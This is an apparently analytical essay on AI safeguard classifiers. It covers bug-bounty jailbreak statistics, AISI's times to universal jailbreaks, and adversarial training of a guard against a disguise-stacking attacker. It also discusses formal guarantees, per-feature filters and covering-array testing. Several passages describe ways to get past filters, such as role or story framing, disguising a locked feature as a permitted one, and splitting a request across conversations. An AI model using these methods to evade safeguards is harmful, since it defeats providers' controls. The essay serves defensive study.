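The rates are in the order Anthropic would hope for, but the counts are tiny. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, a standard choice for rare events. For the probe system, the upper limit is the true rate at which testers would find at most one vulnerability only 2.5% of the time. At that rate, they could expect 5.57 vulnerabilities in a campaign of the same size, and 5.57 ÷ 198 gives 0.028 per thousand. The lower limit is the rate at which they would find at least one only 2.5% of the time.

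The intervals for the oldest and newest systems overlap between 0.010 and 0.028. Two intervals can overlap even when there is good evidence of a difference, so a direct comparison is more informative. Testers found 14 vulnerabilities in 893,000 queries across the two campaigns, and the newest system received 22% of those queries. If the systems were equally robust, the newest should have had about three of the 14 vulnerabilities, and it would have had one or none about 15% of the time. Even a result of no vulnerabilities would have occurred by chance 3% of the time. The newest system may well be the most robust, but there was too little testing to establish this.

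There is somewhat better evidence that judging the request and answer together helps. The three systems that do this had a total of eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the oldest system, a result at least this favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time. The systems were grouped after the results were known, so this comparison deserves some caution.

All these calculations assume that discoveries are independent. But a skilled tester who finds one vulnerability may find a variation of it the next day, so the real uncertainty is larger.

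The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of effort. The newest system received about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds, so many were probably small variations on the same idea. The team counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because some participants might have been using the free access for other work.

### What changed between the campaigns

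For the two cascades, the team replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants test questions with their rubrics. It also raised the top reward to $35,000, paid a bonus for especially detailed answers and cut the rewards for attacks that worked on only a few questions. The extra help and money are unlikely to explain the lower rates, because they should have made participants more successful. The new questions could have raised or lowered the rates.

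The guarded models differed too, but Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much for the comparison between the two single-stage systems, because Sharma and colleagues had found that overall robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The newer systems didn't gain robustness by refusing more ordinary requests, since the oldest system refused 0.073% of production traffic and the other three refused between 0.036% and 0.050%.

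Some attacks got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail the unguarded model gave. Participants found four of these against the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates, and one against the single exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against either cascade. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. If a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak, that may only mean that people who could have found one didn't take part.

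Testers took 30 hours to find the one vulnerability in the newest system, and they found at least one faster in every other system. This comparison is statistically biased in favour of the newest system, because the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery.

Human testers also find faults unrelated to the classifier's judgement. Cunningham and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs sometimes worked as jailbreaks, so they recommend testing the service end to end.

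### How long experts need

AISI measures robustness by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares tests for biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. The experts broke the earlier system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed over seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the later one. AISI expects a novice would need far longer, but it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

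The time needed to break a single model varies widely by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Companies often build extra monitoring for one subject and leave the others with weaker protection. A provider with several gates therefore needs a separate test result for each one.

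In 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

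The next model had a similar result despite OpenAI's large automated search. According to an account of the GPT-5.6 system card by the security vendor Penligent, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

These times measure all of a system's safeguards together, so they don't show how much the input classifier contributed. They also depend on the attackers' skills and tools, which improve over time. Times of six hours for a 2026 cyber safeguard and seven hours for a 2025 biology safeguard therefore don't show that the two are about equally strong.

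Making the main model more capable doesn't reliably make it harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can process a language or encoding that the monitoring model can't. Ball and colleagues use this gap in ability in their impossibility proof. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences.

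### Training against an attacker that keeps changing

One way to put in that work is adversarial training, where a developer repeatedly attacks the filter and trains it on the results. Qi and colleagues started with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and ran 20 rounds of this loop:

1. The attacker disguises harmful and harmless requests, making up to 20 attempts on each to get a wrong verdict from the current guard.
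2. Another language model discards any version that no longer asks for the same thing or no longer deserves the same label.
3. The guard trains on the remaining disguised requests and on the undisguised originals.
4. The attacker updates its methods and starts again on the newly trained guard.

The training loss for a request x with label y and disguised version x̃ is

L = CE(G(x̃), y) + λ × CE(G(x), y).

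G is the guard, and CE is the cross-entropy penalty. The first term corrects mistakes on disguised requests, and the second keeps the guard accurate on plain ones. λ is the weight on the second term, which the researchers set to 1.

The attacker keeps a pool of disguise strategies, which grew from 50 to 200. They include changes to the format of a request, the social role of the person asking, and the story around it. The attacker collects strategies from public sources, then combines and alters them. A new strategy joins the pool only if it succeeds at least 80% of the time against a small open model. When a disguise fails, the attacker adds another on top, up to a total of three, favouring strategies that have worked in that position before.

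Adversarial training raised the average share of harmful requests caught on nine benchmarks from 84.7% to 95.0%. The best other guard in the comparison, YuFeng-XGuard, caught 89.0%. Training with the same number of examples, but on a fixed set of attacks generated by the final attacker, raised the share to 89.6%. About half of the improvement therefore came from generating new attacks as the guard changed.

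DARWIN's guard passed nearly all harmless requests on six standard benchmarks, but this is weak evidence because those benchmarks consist of questions on subjects such as school science and arithmetic. Two harder sets, XSTest and JBB-Benign, contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On XSTest, DARWIN's guard passed 97.6% of requests and YuFeng-XGuard passed 94.0%. On JBB-Benign, DARWIN's guard passed 80.0% and YuFeng-XGuard passed 59.0%, so DARWIN's guard still wrongly blocked one request in five.

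This result depended on disguising the harmless requests too. Each round used nine harmless examples for every harmful one. When the researchers stopped disguising the harmless examples, the pass rate on JBB-Benign fell from 80% to 59%. When they removed the harmless examples, it fell to 25%. Without disguised harmless requests, the guard probably learns to treat disguise as a sign of danger.

To test whether the guard had learned anything general, Qi and colleagues held back whole families of disguise from training. The share of these attacks that got through fell from 54% for an early version of the guard to 26% for the final one. When the attacker used in training was limited to the original 50 strategies, the share fell only to 49%. The held-back attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted them to the final guard would probably get more than 26% through.

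Adversarial training against one attacker may not protect a model against another. Two earlier projects, LSA and MAGIC, trained language models to resist attackers that improved during training, but DARWIN's attacker broke those models on 92% to 100% of requests. A developer who trains a guard this way should therefore test it with an attacker that someone else has built.

For the SQL gate, the same loop could disguise requests that need SQL alongside requests that don't. The checking model would have to confirm that each disguised version still needs SQL, because an attacker can easily get past the gate by turning the request into something Ana is allowed to ask.

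### What a formal guarantee covers

Red-teaming can show that particular attacks fail, but it can't rule out others. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (May 2026) tried to prove that a guard classifier blocks everything in a whole region of possible inputs. They tested their approach on three classifiers they had trained to detect toxic text, built from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

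It is hard to define a useful region of text, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request. Kezins and colleagues instead define the region in the classifier's activations just before its final step. That step is the same calculation that a linear probe makes:

score = σ(w·x + b),

where x is the list of activations and σ converts the total in brackets to a score. The researchers ran 10,000 known toxic texts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting activations. The box gives every activation xᵢ a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ.

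The lowest total anywhere in the box is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

The score always rises with the total, so the corner with the lowest total, z_min, has the lowest score in the box. If σ(z_min) is above the blocking threshold, the classifier blocks every point in the box. The proof is exact and takes very little computation.

A box can fail the test even if the classifier catches every text used to build it. Suppose there are only two activations, with weights 2 and −1 and b = 0, and two toxic texts have activations (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both have a total of 2 and a score of 0.88, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks them. The smallest box around them also contains the corner (1, 4), where the total is −2 and the score is 0.12. The proof therefore fails, although there may be no text with those activations.

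Every box failed for all three classifiers, even when the researchers replaced the single box with several smaller ones. They couldn't convert the failing points back into text, but they did find that some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes were misclassified, with scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. No box containing such a text could have passed, and running the classifier on those texts would have revealed the same problem.

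They also tried a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. They fitted one or more bell-shaped distributions to the toxic activations and calculated how much of the fitted distribution lay above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, that share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT.

These percentages describe the fitted distribution, which may not match real texts well. GPT-2 has a higher guarantee than Llama, yet in a separate test it caught only 85 of 100 toxic texts, while Llama caught all 100. BERT's figure rises to 100% with a much lower threshold, but based on the paper's accuracy figures, it would then block 59 of 100 harmless texts.

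Even a box that passed would offer limited protection against disguise. The proof covers only the classifier's final step, not how the rest of the model turns text into activations. A disguised request might produce activations outside the box, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Ordinary toxic texts can also fall outside it. Llama's single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts in a separate set that wasn't used to build it.

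## Why the number of filter configurations grows with the number of gated features

A provider that sells maths, SQL and summarising separately can have customers with any mixture of the three. Ana has SQL locked, Ben has maths and summarising locked, and a new customer who has bought nothing has all three locked. He et al. reject prompt filters as impractical because of this variety. They compare them with a router that sends each customer's requests to a language model fine-tuned to answer requests for the features that customer has bought and refuse the rest. With N features, they calculate, the provider would need 2ᴺ − 1 of these models. They say prompt filtering "shares the same scalability problem" because the provider would have to train robust classifiers for many feature combinations.

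### Counting the locked sets

For any one customer, each feature, such as maths or SQL, is either locked or unlocked, so N features give 2ᴺ possible locked sets. A customer with nothing locked can use the ordinary model, so the provider needs special models for the other 2ᴺ − 1 sets. That means 15 models for four features, 255 for eight and 1,048,575 for twenty. Each new feature roughly doubles the number, because every existing set can occur with or without it.

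Training a separate classifier for every set of locked features would soon take too long. The smaller HaloGuard model took eight hours to train. At that rate, 255 classifiers would take 85 days on the same hardware, and 1,048,575 would take about 957 years.

Few providers would need a classifier for every possible set of locked features. A service with twenty features and 10,000 customers has at most 10,000 such sets in use, and would have only 21 if it sold the features in tiers, each including everything in the tier below. But He and colleagues consider a service where customers buy features one at a time, and 10,000 classifiers would still be far too many.

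The paper argues against prompt filtering in two sentences and doesn't test the argument. Its experiments compare ways of locking features inside the main model, and neither the main text nor the nine appendices include a prompt filter. The argument therefore depends on whether a filter needs a separate classifier for each locked set.

### One request, eight permission sets

A mixed request might ask for a summary of an email thread and the SQL to fetch the orders the thread mentions, so R = {summarising, SQL}. The strict policy blocks this request for any customer whose locked set L includes either feature.

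| Permission set | Locked set L | Locked features the request needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Maths, SQL, summarising | SQL, summarising | Block |
| Maths | SQL, summarising | SQL, summarising | Block |
| SQL (Ben) | Maths, summarising | Summarising | Block |
| Summarising | Maths, SQL | SQL | Block |
| Maths, SQL | Summarising | Summarising | Block |
| Maths, summarising (Ana) | SQL | SQL | Block |
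| SQL, summarising | Maths | None | Allow |
| Maths, SQL, summarising | None | None | Allow |

Three detectors are enough, even though the same text is blocked for some customers and allowed for others. Each one detects whether the request needs one particular feature. For this request, the correct outputs are "no" for maths, "yes" for SQL and "yes" for summarising, whoever sent it. The provider's software then looks up the customer's locked features and blocks the request if the detector for any of them gave a "yes".

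To write this as a formula, let dᵢ(x) be 1 if detector i finds that request x needs feature i, and 0 otherwise. Let ℓᵢ be 1 if the customer has feature i locked, and 0 otherwise. The rule is to block when

d₁(x)ℓ₁ + d₂(x)ℓ₂ + … + d_N(x)ℓ_N ≥ 1.

If the detectors are right, this rule gives the correct verdict for every customer, because two sets overlap exactly when at least one feature belongs to both. The customer's permissions appear only in the ℓ values, which come from a database. When Ana buys SQL, the provider changes one entry from 1 to 0 without retraining anything.

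The same detectors handle every other request too. Three features give eight possible feature combinations, counting requests that need none of them, and eight possible permission sets. That makes 64 pairings, of which the filter allows 27 and blocks 37. With twenty features there are 4²⁰ pairings, or about 1.1 trillion, and twenty detectors can handle them all.

A router needs 2ᴺ − 1 models to cover every combination of N gated features because it sends each request to a single model, which has to contain all of that customer's locks. A filter can run several detectors on the same request and combine the results. Adding a twenty-first feature therefore requires 1,048,576 more models for the router but only one more detector for the filter.

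A shared detector's mistakes also affect every configuration that uses it. If the SQL detector misses a certain phrasing, any customer with SQL locked can use that phrasing to get around the lock, and half of all possible locked sets include SQL. But correcting the detector once fixes the problem for all of these customers.

He and colleagues use much the same idea in their own system. They train one lock per feature and merge the ones each customer needs, which avoids the combinatorial explosion of training one lock for each combination of features. The paper doesn't consider building a filter this way.

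Merging locks inside a model takes more care than combining yes-or-no answers. For one of their models, He and colleagues list separately tuned strength settings, ranging from 0.5 to 0.9, for 14 of the 15 possible combinations. Each setting is a single number, so tuning one takes much less work than training a model, but the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of locks. A filter can combine its verdicts without such a setting, though false positives add up as more gates run.

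### Detecting several features at once

In machine learning, multi-label classification means assigning any number of labels to one item. A news article can be about both sport and money, and a request can need both SQL and summarising. Only one of the several standard methods has a problem like the one He and colleagues describe.

The label powerset method treats every combination of labels as its own class. With three features, the classifier chooses between eight classes, such as "SQL only" and "SQL and summarising". With ten features, it chooses between 1,024. The method uses only one classifier, but that classifier needs training examples of every class.

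Suppose a developer has 100,000 training requests, and each of ten features appears independently in 5% of them. About 5,000 requests need SQL, and around 166 need only SQL and summarising. About nine need any particular set of three features and no others, and most sets of four don't appear. A label-powerset classifier can't output a combination that is missing from its training data.

Binary relevance avoids this by training a separate yes-or-no detector for each label, as in the three-detector filter. The SQL detector learns from all 5,000 SQL requests, whatever other features they involve, and it can recognise SQL in combinations that were absent from its training data. However, binary relevance ignores connections between features. If SQL requests often also involve maths, a "yes" from the SQL detector is useful evidence about maths, but the maths detector doesn't receive it.

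A classifier chain does pass that evidence on. The developer puts the detectors in order, and each one reads the request along with the outputs of the detectors before it. If rᵢ records whether request x needs feature i, the chain uses the identity

P(r₁, …, r_N | x) = P(r₁ | x) × P(r₂ | x, r₁) × … × P(r_N | x, r₁, …, r_N₋₁).

There are still only N detectors, but together they can represent any pattern of connections between the features. However, an early mistake can cause errors in later detectors, and the results can depend on the order of the detectors. One remedy is to train several chains in different orders and average their predictions.

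These connections matter most for borderline requests. Suppose Ben, who has both maths and summarising locked, sends a request, and the two detectors each estimate a 40% probability that it needs their feature. The probability that it needs at least one of them is 40% if the two features always occur together in requests like this, and 80% if they never do. With a threshold of 50%, the correct verdict therefore depends on a connection that binary relevance doesn't learn. Separate detectors work well when a single locked feature is at 97%, because the combined probability is then at least 97%.

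Several detectors can share one underlying model. With the 384-number embeddings that Ahmed and colleagues used, a logistic-regression detector has 384 weights and one constant. Twenty detectors would have 7,700 learned numbers in total, and the embedding model would run only once per request. Larger guard models can also produce several scores in one pass. The moderation service that Markov and colleagues built returned eight scores, so a developer could block any of 255 combinations of categories without retraining it.

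Any such filter would handle mixed requests badly if its classifier chose between mutually exclusive classes, as many do, because the scores would have to add up to 1. Such a classifier might give the email request 0.7 for summarising and 0.3 for SQL. A threshold of 0.5 would then miss the SQL, even if the evidence for both was strong. Each feature needs its own score between 0 and 1, so that both can be high.

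### Giving the locked set to the classifier

A policy-reading classifier, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, is another way to use one model for every customer. The provider writes one paragraph defining each gated feature. For each request, its software assembles a policy from the paragraphs for that customer's locked features. Ana's policy would contain the SQL paragraph, and Ben's would contain the maths and summarising paragraphs. Twenty paragraphs are enough to assemble all 1,048,575 policies.

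The provider still can't assume that the model applies all of those policies equally well. Longer policies made an untuned model less accurate in Hoover and colleagues' tests, so customers with many locked features might get worse verdicts. Adding a maths rule to Ana's policy might also change how the model judges an SQL request, which can't happen with independent detectors. A provider that assembles policies therefore has to test a sample of them, including long ones.

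The provider could instead use the same prompt for every customer, asking the model to list the gated features that the request needs. The software would then compare the list with the customer's locked features. The model never receives the customer's permissions, so its output can't depend on them. However, the prompt has to define all twenty features even when the customer has only one locked.

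### Where features overlap

A provider that builds its filter from detectors does not have to train a classifier for each locked set. It still has to define the features and recognise them in requests that combine them, and some of this work grows faster than the number of features.

He et al. define a feature as a model capability needed to perform a task. They let the provider decide how finely to divide capabilities, so "maths" could be one feature or be split into "algebra" and "geometry". Splitting a feature gives customers more choice but creates similar features that are hard to tell apart.

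He and colleagues found an overlap even among four features. Their general-knowledge questions included some maths problems, and locking general knowledge in a Llama 3 model lowered its score on the separate maths test from 0.28 to 0.22. They expect any feature-locking technique to have this problem.

When two features overlap, it would be unclear whether a filter should block a request that involves both. Suppose a customer has bought general knowledge but not maths, and asks a quiz question that requires algebra. A strict policy blocks the question, so the customer loses part of what they paid for. If the provider exempts quiz questions, the customer can get maths help by phrasing problems as quiz questions. Someone has to decide between these policies. With N features, there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs that might need such a decision, or 190 for twenty features, though most pairs probably overlap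 too little to cause trouble.

### Requests disguised as permitted ones

A customer can also overlap two features on purpose by presenting a request for a locked feature as a request for one they have bought. Ana might present an SQL task as a maths problem or a summary. Hiding SQL inside maths tests the SQL detector and the reverse tests the maths detector, so with N features there are N(N − 1) ordered pairs of a locked feature and a permitted one that could disguise it. Ana's service has 6 such pairs, and a service with twenty features has 380.

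Requests for one feature disguised as requests for another increase the number of test cases, but not the number of detectors. The SQL detector has to catch SQL requests disguised as requests for any of the other N − 1 gated features, and every customer with SQL locked benefits from the same training.

Ana could use maths and summarising together to hide SQL. If each such mixture of covers needed its own training, the count could become exponential again. With ten features, there are 5,110 ways to choose one locked feature and at least one cover from the other nine. This may be the most charitable reading of the claim that robust classifiers need training on "numerous feature combinations", but the paper gives no evidence that a detector trained on single covers fails when an attacker combines them.

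He and colleagues also simplify their robustness tests by attacking only models with a single locked feature, because they expect a prompt that gets past one lock to work when other features are locked as well. This shortcut works at least as well for filters. If the detectors are independent, the SQL detector gives a disguised request the same score whichever customer sends it, and detectors for the customer's other locked features can only add chances of a block. A customer with only SQL locked therefore has the best chance of getting any given SQL request through, so the developer can measure the worst case without testing every locked set.

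### Mixed requests in the training data

A detector may recognise SQL in a short request but miss it at the end of a long email thread. Whether it learns to handle both depends on its training data, which developers often collect or generate one category at a time. He and colleagues, for example, took maths problems, SQL tasks, conversations to summarise and general-knowledge questions from four separate datasets. Training data drawn from these would include many SQL requests and conversations, but no requests written to combine the two.

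If every long conversation in the training data is a summarising request, the SQL detector can learn to treat length as evidence that a request doesn't need SQL. An email thread followed by one line asking for an SQL query would then look like a summarising request. A filter based on averaged embeddings would be especially prone to this error.

An overall miss rate can hide this failure. Suppose the detector misses 2% of plain SQL requests and 20% of those with a long email thread, and only one in a hundred SQL requests has a thread. Its overall miss rate is 2.18%, close to the rate for plain requests. Ana would soon notice the difference if she regularly pasted in email threads. To find the problem, the developer has to deliberately include mixed requests in the tests.

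### Forbidden combinations of permitted features

Everything so far assumes that a customer who may use two features may use them together, but some policies don't allow that. A bank might let an employee use its assistant to look up customer records and to write emails to people outside the bank, but forbid sending customer data to outsiders. The employee has permission for both features, so the strict policy never blocks a request to email customer data to an outsider. The bank needs an additional rule for the combination.

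The simplest rule uses the bank's existing detectors and blocks any request that needs both features. This also blocks an employee who asks for a customer's address and a thank-you note to a supplier in the same message. To allow that request, the bank has to train a new detector, on separate examples, to recognise customer data going into an outside email.

With ten features there are 45 pairs and 120 triples, so a policy on pairs and triples could require up to 165 extra detectors. Including larger combinations raises the maximum to 1,013. But the actual number depends on how many rules the bank writes. If it forbids five combinations, it needs at most five extra detectors, even if a million combinations are possible.

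The number of decisions in a policy grows exponentially with the number of features only if the verdicts for combinations follow no pattern. Each of the 2ᴺ combinations of N features then needs its own decision, because its verdict can't be worked out from the verdicts for its parts. With twenty features, making and testing over a million decisions would be hard, even though storing a yes or no for each would take only 128 kilobytes. It is hard to think of a commercial or safety reason for such a policy.

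The table compares how quickly these quantities grow. The last two columns give upper limits on the number of special rules, and a provider is unlikely to reach those limits.

| Gated features | Possible locked sets | Detectors | Ordered disguise pairs | Pairs a policy could forbid | Triples a policy could forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 | 56 | 28 | 56 |
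| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | 90 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 380 | 190 | 1,140 |

Rules on combinations are also vulnerable to decomposition attacks. The bank employee could look up the record in one conversation and write the email in another.

### One model with different gates open

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as converging on selective access for their most cyber-capable models. Anthropic's 2026 models are an example of one model with several permission sets. Anthropic's system card calls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "two configurations" of one language model. The table shows the cyber and biology gates for each user group, according to Anthropic's June 2026 launch post.

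| Group, June 2026 | Cyber gate | Biology and chemistry gate |
|---|---|---|
| General users of Fable 5 | Locked | Locked |
| Vetted cyberdefenders using Mythos 5 | Unlocked | Locked |
| Selected biologists, in a planned programme | Locked | Unlocked |

These are all three of the locked sets that the formula 2ᴺ − 1 gives for two gates. A router like the one He and colleagues describe would need three fine-tuned models, but Anthropic uses one underlying model and changes the safeguards. Anthropic also updates the biology and cyber safeguards separately, as it did in August and September, which fits a design with one detector per area. This evidence doesn't show how well the design scales, since a company could also manage to train three separate classifiers.

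The provider can't represent access with a single level from low to high, because the vetted cyberdefenders and biologists can each do work that the other group can't. Heloir Yan (2026) makes this point in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by counting three "permission slips" for one model. Heloir Yan goes too far in adding that no version is more open than another, because each vetted group has a gate open that is closed to general users of Fable 5.

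If a drug company asks in one message for an exploit that demonstrates a flaw in its laboratory software and for a new molecular design, the strict policy blocks the request for all three groups. General users trigger both gates, cyberdefenders trigger the biology gate and biologists trigger the cyber gate. The company would have to split the request and send each half from an account with the right access. This is much easier to work out if the filter reports which gate blocked the request. According to Heloir Yan, Anthropic's developer interface reports which classifier fired.

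A model's name doesn't always identify its permission set. The launch post calls the biologists' version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another. By September, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 through two programmes. The Cyber Verification Program was due to add Mythos-class models. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives its members safeguards designed for professional research and development, "while all other safeguards remain in place". A cyberdefender and a biologist can therefore both use a model called Mythos 5.1 and get different verdicts on the same request. Anthropic also runs separate applications for the cyber and life-sciences capabilities of Mythos 5.2, the current version.

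The biology gate is also no longer simply on or off. The June plan was to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers, but Anthropic now describes the life-sciences programme as a refined set of safeguards that is more permissive for biology. Members of the programme still have a biology filter, but its boundary differs from the one for general users.

Cyber access also has several levels. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced in August that the programme would cover more dual-use work. On October 6, Anthropic replaced its single level of access with the present three tiers. Users outside the programme make up a fourth level. With two levels of biology access, there are 4 × 2 = 8 possible permission sets instead of four.

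Adding levels to a gate needn't multiply the number of detectors either. Anthropic places each applicant at the highest tier they qualify for, which suggests that higher tiers include what lower ones allow. If so, a classifier can assign each cyber request the lowest tier that permits it, and the software can compare that with the user's tier. Four levels have three boundaries, so a system with ten four-level gates would have 30 boundaries to learn, even though it would have 1,048,576 possible permission sets.

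One organisation may also need more than one permission set. Access through the cyber programme covers security work on an organisation's own code and systems. To check a client's code with the model, the organisation has to apply for approval of that service, and each further service needs separate approval. The provider can handle this by adding rows to its permission table, as long as its software can identify which service a request comes from, because the text of a request to scan code often won't show who owns the code.

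OpenAI also grants access by subject. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and admission depends on factors such as their biosafety and security controls and intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use biology, but OpenAI still blocks help with weaponisation and other acute risks. This one subject therefore needs at least two detectors, or one detector with two boundaries, so that OpenAI can lift the dual-use block for approved institutions while keeping the weapons block for everyone.

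## Covering feature combinations in training and testing without listing them all

A provider with one detector per feature still has to check whether the detectors work when a request mixes features, is written in Turkish or is framed as role-play. There are far too many combinations to test them all.

### The size of the full grid

A service with eight gated features has 255 possible locked sets, and a request can draw on any of 256 feature combinations, counting the one that needs no gated feature. If the developer also wants to test ten kinds of disguise in five languages, the full grid has 255 × 256 × 10 × 5 = 3,264,000 cells. About a tenth of these can only reveal false positives, because the request needs nothing that the customer has locked.

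One request per cell would prove little, because a detector that misses 5% of requests passes a single test 95% of the time. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 1%, the developer needs enough requests that a detector with a 1% miss rate would get through the test at most 5% of the time:

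0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most 1% of forbidden requests, a developer needs to test it on 299 such requests without a miss. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the detector misses one request, the developer needs 473 requests instead of 299 to support the 1% limit.

Testing 300 forbidden requests for each of the 255 locked sets would take 76,500 requests, and doing so for every cell of the full grid that contains forbidden requests would take almost 900 million. With so many groups to test, some results would also be misleading by chance. If the filter's true miss rate were 0.1% everywhere, a tenth of the target, about 66 of the locked sets would still show at least one miss. If it were 1% everywhere, about 12 would show no misses.

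With independent detectors, this grid doesn't need to include the locked sets, because only the software that compares the detectors' outputs with the customer's permissions uses them. A computer can check that software on all 65,280 pairings of a locked set and a set of outputs in about a second, without running a model. For access systems with too many cases to try, *Rule Based Systems and the Intersection of Formal Methods and Testing* describes how to derive two arrays of tests from the written rules. All tests in the same array should get the same answer, so a different answer reveals an error.

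The developer then has to test the detectors on mixtures of features, disguises and languages. The developer also has to test a policy-reading classifier with different locked sets.

### Covering arrays

Software testers have a similar problem with programs that have many settings. They solve it with a covering array, a table in which each row is a test and each column is a factor, such as the operating system. In an array of strength t, every combination of values for any t factors appears in at least one row. Testing with such an array is called t-way testing, or pairwise testing when t is 2.

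Rick Kuhn and Raghu Kacker of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Yu Lei of the University of Texas at Arlington have done much of the work on this method. An article by Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) gives the example of a program that has to work with two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols. There are eight possible configurations, but four tests cover every pair of values. The same pattern works for the three features of Ana's service:

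| Test | Maths | SQL | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

You can build this array by hand by filling the top row with "no", then giving each column two "yes" entries and one "no" in the three rows below, in a different arrangement for each column. Any two columns then both have "no" in the top row. They also share a "yes" in one of the lower rows, because two "yes" entries per column can't fit into three rows without overlapping. Since their arrangements differ, each column also has a "yes" where the other has a "no", so the pair covers all four combinations.

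No row has "yes" for all three features, so these tests would not reveal a detector that fails only when a request needs maths, SQL and summarising together.

For 20 features, the same method needs only eight rows. The top row is all "no", and each column gets four "yes" entries in the seven rows below. Two columns must overlap because 4 + 4 is more than 7. There are 35 ways to choose four rows out of seven, so the array has room for up to 35 features. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give the general rule: the smallest pairwise array for k on/off factors has n rows, where n is the smallest number for which

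C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) ≥ k.

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. Seven rows can cover all the pairs for at most 15 features, so 20 features need eight rows. Those eight rows cover all 760 pairwise settings, four for each of the 190 pairs, while the full list of configurations has 1,048,576 rows.

Covering larger combinations takes more rows. For eight on/off features, Lawrence and colleagues list these minimum sizes:

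| Combinations covered | Rows needed |
|---|---|
| Pairs | 6 |
| Triples | 12 |
| Sets of four | 24 |
| Sets of five | 48 to 52 (exact minimum unknown) |
| Sets of six | 85 |
| All eight together | 256 |

According to NIST, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any t features is roughly proportional to vᵗ × log n, for n features with v values each. Adding a feature therefore adds few tests, but raising t adds many. Slides on *Access Control Policy Tool ACPT*, a tool for testing access rules, give the example of 34 on/off switches, which have 17 billion possible settings. Covering every combination takes 11 tests for pairs of switches, 85 for sets of four and 522 for sets of six. The generated set for pairs has three more tests than the minimum of eight.

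### What the evidence from software faults is worth here

Pairwise testing is useful only if most failures depend on few factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most failures in the software NIST studied between 1999 and 2004, and that progressively fewer failures involved three or more. *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a 2009 article reprinted in LogiGear Magazine, reports that in one web server a single value caused about 40% of failures and a pair caused another 30%. Combinations of up to three values accounted for almost 90%. NIST has never seen a failure that needed more than six factors, so it describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", though it doesn't guarantee that this finds every defect.

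If two settings together crash a program, they usually crash it every time, so one test is enough. A filter, by contrast, might miss only 10% of SQL requests that come after a long email thread, so testing each row of the array takes many requests.

The NIST studies also looked at accidental faults, whereas attackers look for the combinations that a developer left out. A weakness that appears only with one particular combination of three disguises may never affect an ordinary customer, but an attacker who finds it can use it for every request. The attacker that Qi and colleagues built combined up to three disguises.

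In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) compared covering combinations with searching for failures. They tested six language models without a filter, varying the topic, style and spelling of harmful prompts. Their search starts with 20 random combinations, uses a model to write the prompts, and scores how unsafe the answers are. It then recombines and alters the highest-scoring combinations. On average, the search's prompts caused failures 2.2 times as often as those from the best alternative method, while four-way testing did about as well as picking combinations at random.

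For four of the six models, however, random and four-way testing found a wider range of failures than the search, which tended to stay near weaknesses it had already found. A developer who wants to know about every kind of weakness therefore has a reason to use these tests as well as the search.

### How the choice of factors changes the guarantee

Two test suites can both cover every pair and still test very different things. Wan and Wang (2026) demonstrate this in *M3-Test* with four models that answer questions about images. They altered each image in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors, with each alteration applied at four strengths. That gives 20 altered versions of each image and 20 of each question, or 400 combinations.

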